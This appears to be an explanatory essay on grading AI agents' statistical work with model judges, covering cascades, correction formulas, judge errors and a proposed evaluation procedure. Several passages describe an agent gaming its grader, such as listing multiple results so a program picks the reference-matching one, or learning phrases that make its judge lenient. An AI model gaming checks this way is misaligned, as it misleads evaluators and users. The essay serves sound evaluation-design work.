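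A gate with many questions can also reject a lot of good work. If a judge wrongly answers "no" 5% of the time, independently on each of six questions, only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of flawless runs will pass. Four flawless attempts at a task will all pass only 29% of the time. False alarms seem to have had little effect on the drop, though errors at this rate could have caused much of it. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes on airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. They checked only violations that the judge had reported, so the number it missed is unknown.

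The gate also treats every violation as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In data analysis, this would repeat the problem with AgentPex, so a gate should include only faults that could change the conclusion. They also note that their questions can't detect when an agent reaches a correct output through flawed inference, so a gate for statistical work needs its own questions.

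*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports results under both rules for 600 computer tasks in which an agent receives conflicting information. GPT-6 Astra satisfied an average of 66.8% of the checks per task, but every required check in only 28.7% of tasks. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 64.2% and 25.2%. The average is useful for measuring partial progress, and the stricter figure is more useful when any single failure would spoil the user's work.

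About 35% of the scored checks in that benchmark are ordinary code, and a model judge handles the rest. Lai and colleagues base several of their main findings on the code checks alone, so the judge's errors can't affect those findings.

### Cascades

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested a grading cascade on 153 statistical questions with numerical answers. The agent system, LAMBDA, ran on GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini. A program first searched the agent's output for a number within 2% of the reference answer. If it found none, GPT-4o mini read the full output, picked out the agent's intended answer and checked whether it was within 3% of the reference. A person then reviewed every task and found 72 correct answers. Recall (sensitivity) is the share of those 72 that a grader accepted.

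| Grader | Recall | False passes among 81 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the output | 26% | 0 |
| Program that looks for the part of the output most like the question | 86% | 0 |
| Program followed by GPT-4o mini | 97% | 0 |

When the programs failed, it was usually because they picked the wrong number. In one run, the agent correctly printed a probability of 0.61, but the program took the 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places. The results also depended on follow-up prompts that asked the agent for just the number. Without them, the full cascade's recall would have been only 35%.

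Zero false passes in 81 wrong answers is consistent with a true false-pass rate of up to about 4%. A single annotator produced the labels and could see the automated grades while screening short excerpts. The annotator read the full transcripts before assigning the final labels, but seeing the grades earlier may still have inflated the agreement between labels and grades.

The second program in the table has a more serious weakness. When the relevant part of the output contains several numbers, the program picks the one nearest the reference answer, so it uses the answer key to decide what the agent's answer was. Suppose the agent in the clinic trial gives a p-value of 0.012, concludes that the programme works, and then mentions that an alternative analysis gave 0.18. If the reference is 0.18, the program will select that figure and accept the work, although the agent based its conclusion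 on 0.012. An agent could exploit this by listing several results. The program limits the risk by asking for a single number when it finds more than three candidates, and the weakness produced no false passes in this study. GPT-4o mini avoids the problem by picking out the answer before it sees the reference.

The cascade can't correct such a mistake automatically, because the program passes only its rejections to GPT-4o mini. The direction in which cases move determines which errors a second grader can fix. If two graders have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and specificities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, then

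- if both must accept: sensitivity = s₁s₂ and specificity = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
- if either may accept: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) and specificity = p₁p₂

If two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, requiring a positive result from both gives a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.96, while accepting a positive result from either gives 0.99 and 0.64. Passing only rejected work to the next grader suits a program that often fails to recognize a correct number. It suits method grading less well, because the main danger there is that the first grader accepts invalid work.

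One rejected answer shows why some cases need an expert. The task was to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that expensive drone blades pass inspection 3% more often than standard ones. The agent used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got 0.006. The reference answer, from a two-sided test, was 0.012. Both automated graders rejected the agent's answer, but neither could identify the reason for the discrepancy. Zheng and Hsu call the choice of test a genuine analytical error in one place and statistically defensible in another. Since the hypothesis is directional, a one-sided test seems defensible if the agent states it clearly. The answer would have passed under P-Bench's looser tolerance, because the two p-values correspond to z-scores only 0.24 apart.

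### How much a programmatic check adds to a judge

Suppose 20 of 100 analyses are valid, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It accepts 18 of the 20 valid analyses and 16 of the 80 invalid ones. The judge is right about 82 of the 100 analyses, but only 18 of the 34 it accepts, or 53%, are valid.

Now suppose a programmatic check first removes half of the invalid analyses and none of the valid ones. The judge then receives 20 valid analyses and 40 invalid ones, and accepts 18 of the valid ones and 8 of the invalid ones. This raises the valid share of accepted analyses to 18 of 26, or 69%.

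The calculation assumes that the judge is as likely to accept the invalid analyses that remain as the ones the check removed. In practice, the benefit depends on which analyses the check catches:

| Invalid analyses that the check removes | Accepted by the judge | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 53% |
| 40 that the judge would have rejected anyway | 34 | 53% |
| 40 unrelated to the judge's errors | 26 | 69% |
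| 40 that include all 16 the judge would have accepted | 18 | 100% |

Programmatic checks are therefore best aimed at the faults that model judges tend to miss. Judges already find most contradictions between numbers in a report, so a program that looks for those may add little. Running the agent's method on null data is more promising, because it can expose a standard error that looks plausible but is invalid.

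### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

In the first example, the judge accepts 34% of the analyses although only 20% are valid. Grading more analyses would not remove this bias, but a simple correction can. If θ is the share of analyses that are valid, the judge accepts some valid work and some invalid work:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

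θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14/0.70, which recovers the true 20%. The formula dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a sample that experts have labelled, so the interval has to include that uncertainty:

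variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of analyses the judge graded, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The experts' sample contains m₁ valid and m₀ invalid analyses. Lee and colleagues also make minor adjustments for small samples. With n = 100 and 50 expert labels of each kind, the 95% interval for θ runs from about 1.5% to 38.5%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors is much narrower, from 25% to 43%, but excludes the true value.

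The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure called Youden's J. J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so it is 0 for a judge that guesses, and a weak judge makes the corrected result very unstable. In Zhang and Branson's study, Claude without a reference solution had a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Its J was therefore 0.20, and the correction would multiply any error in the pass rate by five.

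### When the judge's errors differ between agents

The correction can fail badly if someone measures the judge's errors on one agent and applies them to another. Suppose agent A produces valid work 20% of the time, and the judge has the error rates above. Agent B produces valid work only 10% of the time but writes more persuasive reports, so the judge's specificity on its work is 0.60 instead of 0.80. The judge accepts

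0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 45%

of agent B's work, against 34% of agent A's. Correcting B's pass rate with A's error rates gives (0.45 − 0.20)/0.70, or 36%. Agent B now appears to be almost twice as good as agent A when it is really half as good. The correction also widens the misleading gap, from 11 percentage points to 16.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, so using the same correction for both was reasonable. On biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. In one of the biology comparisons, a shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler's simulations also include a case where the shared correction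 gave a result further from the truth than the judge's raw pass rates did.

Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can, because a small sample may fail to detect a real difference. Making this comparison requires expert labels for every agent, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction. Similarly, Bertran and colleagues' auditor gave different models different pass rates, but without its error rates for each model, no correction can show how much of the gap is real.

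### Effects on rankings and training

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, measured how judges' errors affect rankings. They collected 931 runs in which agents tried to complete tasks on a phone, and people labelled each run a success or a failure. They then graded the runs with 30 judges, made from six judging methods and five language models, and the judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. When they used each judge to rank 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, a judge's errors could move an agent by as many as 13 places.

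Judges with higher balanced accuracy tended to produce more reliable rankings, with a correlation of 0.87. Precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, had zero correlation with ranking reliability. This makes sense because a judge can achieve high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, and agents may differ in how obvious their successes are. Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy and ranking quality on the same runs, so the link between them may be weaker on new runs.

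Errors can do more harm when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. Wang and colleagues trained the same small agent with four sources of reward and then measured its success with the benchmark's own checker:

| Source of the reward | Agent's best success rate | Accuracy of the source | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checker | 54.6% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
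| GPT-5 mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. The programmatic checker's lead may be overstated, since the final test appears to have used the same checker, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the three model judges. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 made fewer false passes, and the agent trained with it did slightly better. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when compared at the end of training instead of at their best point.

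There is still good reason to worry more about false passes in training, because a false pass makes the agent more likely to repeat the fault, whereas a false fail withholds a reward from good work. In the example of 100 analyses, 16 of the judge's 34 rewards would go to invalid work. If developers used AutoXRD's score as a reward, a run with a fatal error could earn 0.72. An agent could also learn to include whatever tends to make its judge lenient, such as a sentence that discloses a flaw without fixing it.

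Combining several judges lets an evaluator choose which kind of error to reduce. Wang and colleagues found that accepting a run when at least three of six GPT-5 mini judges voted for it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. The stricter rule makes more sense for training rewards. In a cascade, runs with three or four votes would be natural candidates for human review.

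### Which analyses experts should label

Which analyses experts should review depends on the purpose of the review. To catch as many invalid analyses as possible, they should read the cases where the graders disagree or where a mistake would have serious consequences. To estimate how many analyses are valid, or how often the judge is wrong, they need a random sample that includes both work the judge accepted and work it rejected. If they review only difficult cases, the judge will look less accurate than it is, and if they review only its rejections, they will miss every invalid analysis it accepted.

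How an evaluator uses the labels also affects the result. Suppose the judge has graded thousands of analyses, 20% of them valid, with the same error rates as before, and experts can label 100 of them. The margins below are approximate and come from standard variance formulas.

| Use of the 100 labels | 95% margin on the share of valid work |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, with 50 valid and 50 invalid analyses | ±12.9 points |
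| Correction formula, with a random sample | ±10.7 points |
| Experts' labels alone, with a random sample | ±7.8 points |
| PPI++, with a random sample | ±6.3 points |
| 60 accepted and 40 rejected analyses, weighted | ±5.5 points |

With this judge, the correction formula is worse than using the experts' labels alone. Lee and colleagues recognize that their method beats human labels only for some combinations of sensitivity, specificity and pass rate, so an evaluator should make this comparison before using the formula.

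PPI++ starts from the experts' pass rate and adjusts it for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = experts' pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The factor λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts', and is about 0.5 here. If the judge accepts 34% of all the analyses but only 30% of those in the sample, the sample probably contains too few valid ones, so the estimate rises by two percentage points. In Fiedler's simulations, this method remained reliable when the judge's errors differed between models, because it uses separate labels for each model.

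The last row uses one random sample of the analyses the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. The evaluator multiplies the valid share in each sample by the judge's overall rate for that verdict, then adds the results. On average this gives 0.34 × 18/34 + 0.66 × 2/66 = 0.20. This method does best because the validity of accepted analyses is the most uncertain, so they should get more than their proportional share of the labels.

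Unell, Boneh and colleagues propose another way to choose cases in *Metric Match* (2026), to estimate how closely a judge's scores match human scores. Other language models first score every item, which costs little. A program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to their agreement on the full set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, or needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

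The method gives up the statistical guarantees of random sampling in return for a smaller typical error. It also works only if the language models' disagreements resemble human ones. If every model overlooks clustering, their scores won't help find a subset that represents this fault. The datasets included stories, summaries and medical text, but no statistical analyses. Random samples of accepted and rejected work seem safer for assessing methods.

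### A procedure for one evaluation

Suppose a team wants to compare two agents that have each analysed 1,000 datasets from trials like the clinic trial. The following procedure uses a gate for faults that would change the conclusion, a cascade for uncertain cases, and a weighted sum only for matters such as clarity.

1. Before anyone sees the agents' work, an expert lists the faults that would invalidate the conclusion and several methods that would be acceptable. The team sets up software to record every command and result.

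2. The team gives each question to the cheapest grader that can answer it reliably:

| Question | Grader | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run and reproduce the reported numbers? | Code | Reject |
| Does the analysis include every patient? | Code | Send the list of exclusions to the expert |
| Does the method give close to 5% false positives when code assigns the programme to clinics at random? | Code | Reject if the rate is clearly too high |
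| Does the report describe the method that the code carried out? | Model judge with access to the files | Send to the expert |
| Does the confidence interval support the conclusion? | Model judge | Send to the expert |
| Did the agent have a good reason for its exclusions? | Expert | Reject if they could change the conclusion |
| Is an unusual choice, such as a one-sided test, defensible? | Expert | Reject if it could change the conclusion |

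3. The judge considers one question at a time and quotes its evidence. It doesn't see the expected answer, earlier reviews or the agent's name. The team runs several judges, preferably from different developers, and sends split votes to the expert.

4. The expert decides the cases that the code and judges have passed upward. No analysis fails because of a model judge's opinion alone.

5. For each agent, experts then label random samples of about 60 accepted and 40 rejected analyses without seeing the earlier grades. Because the team draws these samples after step 4, they measure the errors of the whole procedure, including those of the code and the first expert. Two experts label some of the same cases so that the team can report how often they disagree.

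6. The team reports each agent's raw pass rate, its estimated share of valid work with a confidence interval, and the number of analyses that failed for each reason. If the whole procedure has error rates like those in the example, the margin on the difference between the two agents will be about 8 percentage points, so the team shouldn't rank them on a smaller gap.
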